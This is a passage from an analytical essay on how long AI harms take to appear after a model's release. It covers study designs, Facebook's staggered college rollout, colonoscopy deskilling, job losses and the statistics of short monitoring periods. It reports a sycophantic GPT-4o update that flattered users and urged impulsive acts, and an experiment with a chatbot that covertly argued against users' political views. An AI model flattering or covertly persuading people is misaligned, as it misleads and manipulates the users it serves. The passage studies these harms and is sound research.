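The best-known argument for looking beyond release dates comes from Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but gradually. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) divides the path from a model to its effects into four stages: developers create a capability, they build it into products, people learn to use the products, and organizations and laws change to accommodate them. A better model does little to speed up the last two stages.

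A model's release date can be a misleading guide to when people started using it. OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason through a problem before answering, to ChatGPT. Almost a year later, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply only when GPT-5 arrived with a switcher that chose between models automatically. A researcher who dated exposure from the original release would have been wrong by nearly a year for most users.

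Access is also a poor measure of how much people use AI. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan cited estimates that 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that too short for the hard parts of diffusion, such as people reorganizing their work around AI, to begin. By their account, a soak period that fits between two releases would end before most workplaces had changed.

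The argument is more convincing for hiring and schooling than for psychological harms, because a chatbot can distress a user without any firm or law changing first. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI companions and "AI psychosis" took most observers by surprise. They don't expect anyone to predict or prevent every harm, so they conclude that institutions should prepare to react quickly to unforeseen ones, an approach they call resilience.

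They have kept to this view as models have improved. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce STABL, a nonprofit to study how society adapts to AI. They still expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit the pace of social transformation more than progress in capabilities does.

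### Study designs that can outlast a release

A cohort study would recruit trainees now, test them every few months on programming without help, and log which models they use and for how long. It could show whether heavy users change differently from similar people who use AI less. The logs are necessary because someone using a product that switches models automatically may not know which model answered. Such a study would take years of staff time, and participants would give up some privacy.

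Selection can bias a cohort study. If weaker trainees rely on AI more, their poor results may have nothing to do with AI. Dropout shrinks the cohort and may remove the people who were doing worst. If 5% of the remaining participants leave each month, a cohort of 1,000 falls to 540 after a year and 292 after two. Researchers also struggle to separate the effects of different versions when everyone switches at once. If all the trainees move to Opus 5 on the same day and their skills then decline faster, the cause could be Opus 5 or the longer time they have spent using AI. Researchers can separate the two only if some people stay on the old version.

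A randomly assigned holdout group solves the selection problem. The firm could draw lots to keep some trainees without an AI assistant for a year while the others use whichever version is current. The difference between the groups would measure the effect of a year of AI use, averaged over several versions. Keeping a holdout group on Opus 4.8 would show what later versions changed. Giving a holdout group every version without one feature, such as memory of past conversations, would show what that feature does.

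The people in a holdout lose the benefits of whatever the study withholds from them, and a developer may have to keep an old version running. A holdout also fails if its members find another assistant. Suppose everyone in the main group uses AI, and so does a share c of the holdout. The measured difference is then:

(1 − c) × the true effect

If c is a half, the difference shrinks by half, and researchers need about four times as many people to detect it. Individual holdouts also miss harms that spread through a community. For example, a trainee without an assistant still competes for jobs with applicants who have one.

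Staggered access captures more of those wider effects, because whole communities get the technology at different times. Researchers compare the groups by a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in the early group − change in the group still waiting

Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the effects of lasting differences between the groups and of any event, such as a recession, that affects both equally. The method requires some communities to wait, so it stops working once none are waiting. It also gives a wrong answer if the groups were already changing differently.

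Cohorts, holdouts and staggered access all require researchers to decide in advance what to measure. Routine surveillance instead collects reports of whatever goes wrong, much as drug regulators do once a medicine is on sale. It can reveal unexpected harms and costs little per user. But researchers can't calculate a rate of harm from reports alone, because the reports don't show how many people used the product without trouble. People also don't report harms they haven't noticed, and a trainee who never learned to find her own bugs may not know she lacks that skill.

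Outside researchers would struggle to run most of these studies alone. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) write in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that audits of large-scale social impact often need longitudinal analysis, meaning repeated measurement over time. Yet outsiders can typically only send a model inputs and examine its outputs. The developer has the record of who used which version, and only the developer can assign versions at random.

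### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

The most instructive precedent comes from social media. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it admitted US colleges in stages and required a college email address to join. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used this staged rollout to estimate Facebook's effect on students' mental health.

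The three economists compiled opening dates for 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which listed newly admitted colleges. They measured mental health using more than 430,000 responses, from spring 2000 to spring 2008, to a survey that the American College Health Association already ran twice a year. The survey did not ask about Facebook, so they compared students by whether their college had access. That was a reasonable substitute for use, because about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile by September 2005.

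To protect the colleges' privacy, the association itself added the semester when Facebook arrived at each college to the survey data, then removed everything that could identify a college. A similar arrangement could let researchers combine a developer's version logs with health or school records without learning whose data they were using.

The basic equation was:

poor mental health = college effect + survey-wave effect + β × Facebook access + student characteristics

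The college effect accounts for lasting differences between campuses, which matters because Facebook went first to more selective colleges, whose students already reported worse mental health. The survey-wave effect accounts for changes that affected every campus at once. With both accounted for, β measures the effect of Facebook's arrival. Mental health at early and late colleges showed no sign of diverging in the semesters before Facebook arrived, which makes the comparison more credible.

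Braghieri and colleagues estimated β at 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. By their calculation, the share of students with depression rose by 2 percentage points from a baseline of 25%. The share who said that depression, anxiety or seasonal affective disorder had hurt their academic work rose by 3 points from 13%.

The effect also grew with time. By early spring 2006, a Harvard freshman had one full semester of access and a senior had more than three, so the economists could compare students on the same campus. They estimated that five semesters of access raised the probability of a depression diagnosis by about 32% and of being in therapy for depression by about 50%.

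A short experiment might have detected some of this. An earlier study paid people to leave Facebook for a month and found an effect on depression of 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.07 that Braghieri and colleagues found for severe depression. They caution against overinterpreting the similarity because the studies differed in period, population and method. Still, taking a product away for a few weeks could be a cheap first test for some delayed harms, though it would be less useful for lost skills, which may take much longer than a month to recover.

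The staggered rollout provided a control group only until the last colleges got access. Using methods that allow the effect to vary between colleges and over time, the economists could estimate it for only two semesters after Facebook's arrival. Their estimates for longer exposure depend on comparing students who had access for different lengths of time. The study also can't show how later features, such as news pages, affected users.

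The harm took far longer to detect than to develop. The effect was measurable within two semesters, so the latency was at most about a year. The last survey responses date from spring 2008, but Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2021) did not circulate their working paper until August 2021. They described its estimates as the first to use a natural experiment of this kind. The detection lag was therefore more than 16 years, and by 2021, 4.3 billion people had a social media account. The journal version followed in November 2022, more than 18 years after Facebook opened.

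Nearly all of that lag was avoidable. The survey was already running when Facebook launched, and someone could have matched it to the opening dates by 2008. Better records would also have helped. In fall 2005, Facebook moved its list of colleges to a page that the web archive rarely copied, so the economists had to assign that semester to every college without a known date. After spring 2008, the association revised its survey so heavily that later answers were hard to compare with earlier ones. A study of AI users could avoid both problems by logging access dates as they occur and keeping its core questions the same.

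### How little staggered access AI releases offer

AI developers now rarely stagger releases as Facebook did. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market.

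Even the most promising delay would make a weak experiment. The web version of Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days after the US, while it was the top model on Epoch AI's index. But European software developers could build it into their products from the first day, and their customers could use other chatbots in the meantime. The gap was also much shorter than the two semesters available in the Facebook study.

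The reasons for the delays are more encouraging for researchers. GovAI counts 68 delays or non-releases and tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. A dispute over personal data probably has little to do with whether Europeans' mental health or job prospects were already changing, so a delay it causes is less likely to bias a comparison. Image, audio and live video features seem to have faced greater barriers than text, so a late-arriving voice feature might be a better subject for a study than a whole model.

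Developers sometimes release a model only to selected organizations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. Some organizations then have access while others don't, but those chosen for their cybersecurity work, for example, are too unusual to compare with everyone else.

Another source of variation, based on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, is that schools and firms adopt AI at different times even if access is nearly simultaneous. A state could give an AI assistant to a randomly chosen third of its school districts each year. Each district would use the current version, and developers would not have to delay releases. Districts still waiting during the first two years could serve as controls. Since many children already use chatbots at home, the study would measure the effect of AI at school rather than of AI in general.

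### Monitoring proposals from 2026

Two proposals from 2026 would extend surveillance after release. One, *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026), calls for "lifespan-calibrated" evaluation, meaning evaluation that accounts for the user's stage of life. It argues that developers test models as if every user were a typical adult. It would divide users into six life stages and assess risks such as mistaking the system for something it isn't, or handing over a skill they are still learning.

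Williams and Scurrell's plan combines simulated users, expert testers and continuous monitoring of real use, all run by organizations independent of the developers. The monitoring is the part that could detect delayed harms. It would compare each age group with its own baseline, because longer sessions might be healthy in adults but a sign of dependency in teenagers. For people aged 18 to 25, it would track how well they perform tasks without AI, which the trainees' firm would also need to measure.

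Most of the proposal has yet to be carried out. Williams and Scurrell call the loss of skills among learners a hypothesis, because earlier studies of handing mental work to machines looked at adults. They also warn that monitoring by age could confuse the effects of aging with differences between generations. Current practice falls far short of what they propose, and they cite research finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after release.

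In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built a working system that looks for AI harms in social media posts. They used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model selected 575,000 as being about AI harms and sorted them into 12 categories with 47 narrower types. When the team checked a sample of 100 posts, the model had found 97% of the posts that were about AI harm, but 30% of the posts it had selected were not.

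About 8,500 posts expressed grief over the loss of an AI companion. Such posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Both surges were visible within days. The harm came from the change between models, so a soak of any length that ended before GPT-4o's withdrawal would have missed it. Replacing models more often also creates more occasions for such grief.

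The system is much less suited to slow harms. Rowe and colleagues track topics over time, not individuals, so they can't tell whether a user is worse off after a year. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The team describes the method as a scouting tool that can direct slower research to the right places. For instance, researchers could use a steady rise in complaints about employers imposing AI before it was ready to decide which workplaces to recruit for a cohort.

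### Finding a harm without finding its cause

The main objection to following people is that it may reveal a harm without showing what to change. A cohort study might find in 2028 that programmers who trained with AI are worse at fixing bugs than those who trained without it. By then, the first group would have used a dozen versions from three companies, and most of those versions would no longer be available. Each company could blame a rival's model or one of its own that it had already replaced. Williams and Scurrell write that developmental harms "surface slowly and attribute poorly", and they accept that it is hard to separate AI's effects from changes in education and the economy.

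Supporters can reply that the best remedy may not involve the model. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, which gives individuals, organizations and governments many opportunities to influence them. Even without knowing which version had done the most damage, the trainees' firm could require them to write code unaided two days a week. If trainees lose skills at a similar rate on every version, that would be a good reason to change how they work instead of waiting for a better model.

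Long-term studies can also provide evidence about how harms occur. Braghieri and colleagues found larger effects among students who lived off campus, did not belong to a fraternity or sorority, or came from poorer backgrounds. Facebook also changed what students believed about their peers' drinking. The economists found no significant evidence that disruptive internet use explained the harm, and concluded that unfavorable comparison with other students was the likelier cause. Designers could change how the site displayed other people's lives, which might help more than limiting time online. The Reddit posts about lost companions also suggest changes, such as advance notice, gradual retirement and chat histories that users can keep.

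This reply is persuasive when the harm comes from a habit or a feature that many versions share, but weaker when it comes from a single update that everyone received on the same day. If an assistant became slightly more flattering in March, a cohort study might show users growing more dependent by the end of the year, but it could not separate the update's effect from that of everything else that had changed. To do that, the developer would have to withhold the update from a randomly chosen group when it was released, before anyone had reason to suspect it.

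## How long different harms take to appear

The damage such an update can do before anyone acts depends on how long its effects take to appear, which researchers have measured for very few harms. To measure this latency, they need to know when people first used a system and check the same outcome repeatedly afterwards. If they check only once, after a month, they can learn that a harm appeared within that month, but finding nothing doesn't rule out a harm that may appear later.

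The date a harm became public is a poor substitute for the date it began, because it also reflects how long the harm took to detect. For example, dating Facebook's effect on students by when the evidence was published would suggest that social media takes 17 years to affect people.

### Days: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o, and it finished the rollout the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.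 ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no formal test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI sided with the users. The company thinks one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers.

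The A/B test was in effect a small soak test, but running it for longer would probably not have helped. It measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery, so OpenAI needed a test for sycophancy more than another month of A/B testing.

OpenAI took three days to notice a fault in the model, but harm to users could take longer to appear. OpenAI named mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior as concerns, but did not report in either statement how many people were harmed. If someone resigned from a job that Saturday because the model praised the idea, the consequences would have appeared weeks after the rollback, when the company had no reason to connect them with the update.

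OpenAI disclosed that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, or roughly one every ten weeks, all under the same name. It acknowledged that its release notes for the April update gave too little detail about the changes.

### Weeks: loneliness, attachment and persuasion

Trials that last a few weeks can follow people past the novelty of a new product, while shorter ones tend to produce results that favor chatbots. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long study in which people felt less lonely after every daily session with a chatbot. The control group also became less lonely over the week, probably because of the repeated questioning, but the chatbot users were clearly less lonely than the controls on four of the seven days.

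*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reports a more mixed result. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or free conversation. By the end, participants were very slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether it caused either change. They note that holidays or the season might explain both.

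People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Voice users did somewhat better than text users overall, but this advantage shrank or disappeared with longer daily use.

But participants chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to nearly 28. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The trial therefore can't establish that heavy use causes loneliness, though if it does, four weeks are enough for some of the effect to show. The trial also provides little evidence about people who spend hours a day with a chatbot, since the average participant spent just over five minutes.

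A control group without AI would have helped with the first problem. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had one. Some people chatted with the companion app Replika for three weeks while others played word games, and the researchers checked four weeks later what each participant was still using. They note that earlier trials of this kind had assigned people to a chatbot for three to five weeks. Most release intervals in the developers' main lines are longer than that.

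The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford ran a trial that reveals more about timing, because the researchers controlled the model's behavior and took measurements throughout. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model that no developer could update during the study. They varied how relationship-seeking the model was, which included how much it used humor, simulated emotion, talked about itself and showed interest in the user. To do this, they built a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. A multiplier set the dose, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the model's normal behavior) to +1 (very warm).

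The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to five doses. Participants talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered further questions a month later.

At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, but their attachment had grown. Participants with warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness increased over the month, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. At the end, 44% of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their model, with odds twice as high as in the one-conversation group.

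In 23% of participants, liking for the model fell while sadness at parting from it rose, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependence forming. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people who use a warm model instead of a cold one. This becomes one extra case for every 11 people if the warm model's users also talk about emotional matters and the cold model's users talk about politics.

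The researchers used the one-conversation group to narrow down when some effects appear. After four weeks, people who had used warm versions were about six points more interested in seeking AI companionship and about five points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. A single conversation had no detectable effect on either measure, so both changes probably take more than one conversation but no more than four weeks to appear. Participants settled sooner on whether their AI was more like a tool or a friend, doing so by the end of the first week, and their views hardly changed after that.

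None of these changes is necessarily harmful. Kirk and colleagues found that a warmer model had no effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with the one-conversation group suggests that political conversations helped and emotional ones made no difference, although the researchers did not randomize people between the two trials.

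A developer who ran this trial as a four-week soak test and measured only well-being would have approved the warm model. Measuring attachment would have given them reason to continue, since people were growing sadder at parting from the model as the study ended. The trial doesn't show whether that attachment would have faded in the second month or begun to take time away from friends and sleep.

An experiment on political persuasion is evidence that longer exposure does not always have a larger effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used the unmodified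 chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Other experiments suggest a reason for the difference. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, analyzed nearly 19,000 conversations and found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, apparently because it supplied more information faster. When they limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. A chatbot that has to wait for the topic to arise has few chances to supply that much information, so participants in the eight-week study may have been exposed to its arguments for only a few minutes.

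At the same rate of growth, the covert effect would have taken about 85 weeks to equal the effect of one open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument. Their result covers only one policy and two months, and a one-point shift could still decide a close vote. But it means that researchers planning a soak should record how often users encounter the behavior, as well as how many weeks pass.

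### Months: doctors' skills after working with AI

The most closely dated evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors who had become used to this help performed without it.

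Four Polish centers introduced Olympus's ENDO-AID software between November 25 and December 14, 2021, after which doctors had AI help on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after, excluding the first 100 examinations at each center while doctors got used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

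If the AI caused that fall, the latency was at most three and a half months, from the first center's start to the last examination on March 9, 2022. The detection lag was nearly three and a half years from that examination, because Budzyń and colleagues finished collecting the data in October 2022 and their paper appeared on August 12, 2025. A center that tracked its own unassisted detection rate could have noticed the drop in the spring of 2022.

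The timing of the fall is more certain than its cause. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients before and after differed, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. More of the later patients were men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but the later patients were also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. However, all four centers adopted the software within three weeks of each other, so there was no center without it to compare against in case something else changed that winter.

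It is also unclear whether patients were harmed. The doctors found advanced adenomas about as often as before, and they found cancer in eight patients after the change and six before it. These numbers are too small to be reassuring, and the study does not report how long missed cancers take to appear.

A plausible mechanism is that doctors get used to waiting for AI to mark polyps, then search less actively when they work without it. Zhou describes an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes traveled less far across the screen when AI was marking polyps for them.

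Norwegian researchers have since run a longer trial. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, and the study used a single version of the software, GI Genius, throughout. The researchers recorded how often a doctor found a polyp at least five millimeters across:

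| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers tested them without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the loss would appear quickly and be reversible, which would weaken the case for waiting in this instance. But a hospital that has adopted AI is unlikely to give it up, so its doctors would keep using it, as the Polish doctors did, and be at their weakest whenever the software failed.

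The Norwegian trial can't rule out a modest lasting loss either, partly because three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. The less experienced group's final-phase examinations came an average of 17 months after those in the first phase, and doctors early in their careers normally improve in that time. Yet their adjusted detection rate was almost the same at the end as at the start. They may have already stopped improving, or AI may have prevented progress they would otherwise have made. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time by itself, but time and phase advanced together, so their effects are hard to separate.

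The trainee programmers in the opening example would pose the same problem. They would improve every month with or without Opus 4.8, and the harm would be that they improved more slowly with it. A firm that compared each trainee only with her own earlier results would see her improving and miss the harm.

A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues supports the same conclusion as the Norwegian one. Doctors' unassisted detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls the result a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, since doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

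*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, classes the Polish finding as a "signal", its term for results that rest on one study or on a design open to other explanations. That is a fair description. The Polish study has the clearest dates of any study of lost skill discussed here, but the effect may be temporary, and the software does much less than a chatbot that can do a trainee's whole task.

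### Severe psychological harm

The available records of the gravest harms are large counts and individual tragedies, and latency can't be calculated from either. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so these shares amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

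The figures show how common distress is among users, but not how much of it ChatGPT caused. In any group of 800 million people, many are in crisis in a given week, and some turn to a chatbot for that reason. To estimate latency, OpenAI would have to follow the same accounts over time and check whether signs of distress came before or after heavy use. To establish cause, it would also have to compare those users with similar people who used ChatGPT less or not at all.

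Court filings contain individual timelines. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about suicide. He died in April 2025. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused his death. In an earlier case, Megan Garcia alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, began using the companion service Character.AI in April 2023. He died in February 2024.

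About seven months passed between first use and death in one case and ten in the other. Neither interval can be taken as the latency of the harm, because a change in the conversations months later may matter more than first use, and a complaint gives only one side's account of that change. Families sue after a death, so the filings also leave out everyone who used the same product for just as long without harm.

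Still, both intervals are much longer than the chatbot trials described above, which were also too small to detect rare events. If 0.07% of participants developed signs of psychosis or mania, a study the size of Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial would average one or two cases. That trial found that warm models had no average effect on mental health, but such models could still seriously harm a few vulnerable users, and Kirk and colleagues cite reports of such harm.

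### Years: entry-level jobs

With employment, even the start of exposure is uncertain. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used records from the payroll company ADP. It found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline. The data ran to July 2025 and the paper came out that August, so the detection lag was short once the decline was measurable.

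The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, studied the whole US labor market and reported in October 2025 that it had found no discernible disruption in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations was changing only a little faster than it had when computers and the internet spread. This is compatible with the Stanford result, because young workers in a few occupations make up a small part of the workforce, and a 13% fall among them would barely alter the national mix.

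The main dispute is over what caused the fall in employment among young workers. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors adjusted for shocks that hit a whole firm, which should remove the effect of a general hiring freeze. The adjustment works less well if firms cutting costs stop hiring junior programmers first, as they might have done without AI.

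In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios. The estimate assumes that the trend would otherwise have continued. They attribute the gap to people employers never hired, and consider AI a possible cause. They date the start of a fall in white-collar employment to April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release. Few firms could have reorganized their work around language models by then, so other causes probably explain at least the early decline.

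Economists often count from ChatGPT's release because it is the one date all firms share. But each firm's exposure starts when it adopts AI, or perhaps when its managers begin to expect that they will. A decision not to advertise a job also leaves much less of a record than a dismissal. Even if AI caused the whole decline in the Stanford data, one could say only that the effect appeared within 32 months of the release, during which employers went from GPT-3.5 to models that could work through a programming task on their own.

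The table orders these cases by the time from first exposure to the first reported sign. Nobody has measured a latency for harm to users of the sycophantic GPT-4o, for loneliness caused by chatbots, for severe psychological harm or for lost entry-level jobs.

| Effect | AI system | First reported sign | Published | What is known about latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers (OpenAI) | GPT-4o update | 3 days | May 2025 | Harm to users not measured |
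| Interest in AI companionship (Kirk and colleagues) | Steered Llama-3.1-70B | Within 4 weeks | December 2025 | At most 4 weeks, though not clearly a harm |
| Loneliness among heavy users (Fang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | Within 4 weeks | March 2025 | Not measured, because cause is unclear |
| Opinions changed covertly (Velez and colleagues) | Custom chatbot | Within 8 weeks | November 2026 | At most 8 weeks for a very small effect |
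| Fewer adenomas found without AI (Budzyń and colleagues) | ENDO-AID | Within 3.5 months | August 2025 | At most 3.5 months, if AI was the cause |
| Severe psychological harm | ChatGPT, Character.AI | 7 and 10 months to death in two lawsuits | Lawsuits of 2024 and 2025 | Not measured |
| Fewer entry-level jobs | Many models | Within 32 months of ChatGPT's release | August 2025 | Not measured, because start and cause are unclear |

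## How much a soak period of a given length can reveal

Harm latency varies from person to person, but the condition that a soak must last at least L + D treats it as a single number. One trainee might fall behind after a month with a coding assistant and another after a year. A soak will therefore usually reveal only some of a delayed harm, and anyone planning one needs to estimate roughly how much it would miss.

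### The visible share of a delayed harm

Let F(t) be the share of all eventual harms that have occurred by time t after first exposure. If everyone starts using a model on its release day, and someone notices each harm as it happens, a soak of length T reveals the share F(T).

In practice, users arrive over time. A person who joined at time s has used the model for only T − s when the soak ends. If equal numbers join each day, the visible share is the average of F from 0 to T:

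visible share = (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ F(t) dt

Calculating numbers from this requires assuming a shape for F. A common choice for delays is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. This gives F(t) = Φ(ln(t/m)/σ), where m is the median latency, σ is the spread of the logarithm, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses σ = 1. With a median of six months, about two-thirds of harms appear between 2 and 16 months after first exposure. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured this curve for any of AI's slow harms.

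| Length of soak | Median 6 months, all start on day one | Median 6 months, steady arrivals | Median 3 months, all start on day one | Median 12 months, all start on day one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.5% | 0.1% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 7 weeks | 9% | 3% | 27% | 2% |
| 2 months | 14% | 5% | 34% | 4% |
| 3 months | 24% | 10% | 50% | 8% |
| 6 months | 50% | 24% | 76% | 24% |
| 12 months | 76% | 44% | 92% | 50% |

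If the median harm takes six months to appear, a soak as long as Anthropic's 14-day wait would reveal 0.5% of harms, even if every user started on the first day. A soak of 60 to 90 days would reveal between 13% and 24%. If users instead arrived at a steady rate, even a full year would miss more than half.

For a given σ, the share of harms revealed depends only on the ratio of T to m, so doubling the median latency has the same effect as halving the soak. The spread also matters a good deal. If σ is 0.5, so that most people are harmed at around the same time, a two-month soak reveals only 1.4% of the harms instead of 14%. If σ is 1.5, it reveals 23%. A developer would therefore need to know both the median and the spread to tell whether a two-month soak was nearly useless or moderately informative.

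A short soak can reveal more if researchers measure something that changes before the harm appears. For example, trainees may stop attempting problems on their own long before their test scores suffer. If the median time to that change is one month, a two-month soak would catch 76% of the cases. But the early sign has to predict the later harm, and confirming that it does requires following people for the full period at least once.

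### Why early data favor fast harms

A soak period reveals less when the user base is growing quickly. If the number of new users doubles every month, then after six months about half of all users have joined within the last month, and the visible share is about 9%, compared with 24% if users arrive at a steady rate. A popular product can therefore have a huge number of users but very few who have used it for long.

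The harms that appear early are also unrepresentative. Suppose two harms will eventually affect equal numbers of people, but one has a median latency of two weeks and the other a year. After three months of steady arrivals, reports of the fast harm would outnumber reports of the slow one by about 28 to 1. Someone who ranked problems by number of reports would put nearly all the effort into the fast harm.

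Statisticians call this right truncation. The data include only people whose harm has already happened, so they leave out the longest delays. In the example with a six-month median, the harms visible after six months of steady arrivals would have a median latency of only 2.2 months. An analyst who mistook that figure for the true median might conclude that a six-month soak had been more than long enough.

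Epidemiologists face the same problem at the start of an outbreak. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park et al., 2024) cites an estimate from early 2020 that COVID-19 took an average of 3.49 days to produce symptoms. Correcting for truncation raised the average to 4.69 days and the estimated quarantine needed to cover 99% of cases from 10 days to 14.

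Correction is possible when the delay is known. Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009), in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, divide the death rate observed so far by a "factor of underestimation" u, which is the visible share under another name. If cases grow at a constant rate r and delays follow an exponential distribution with mean M, then:

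u = 1/(1 + rM)

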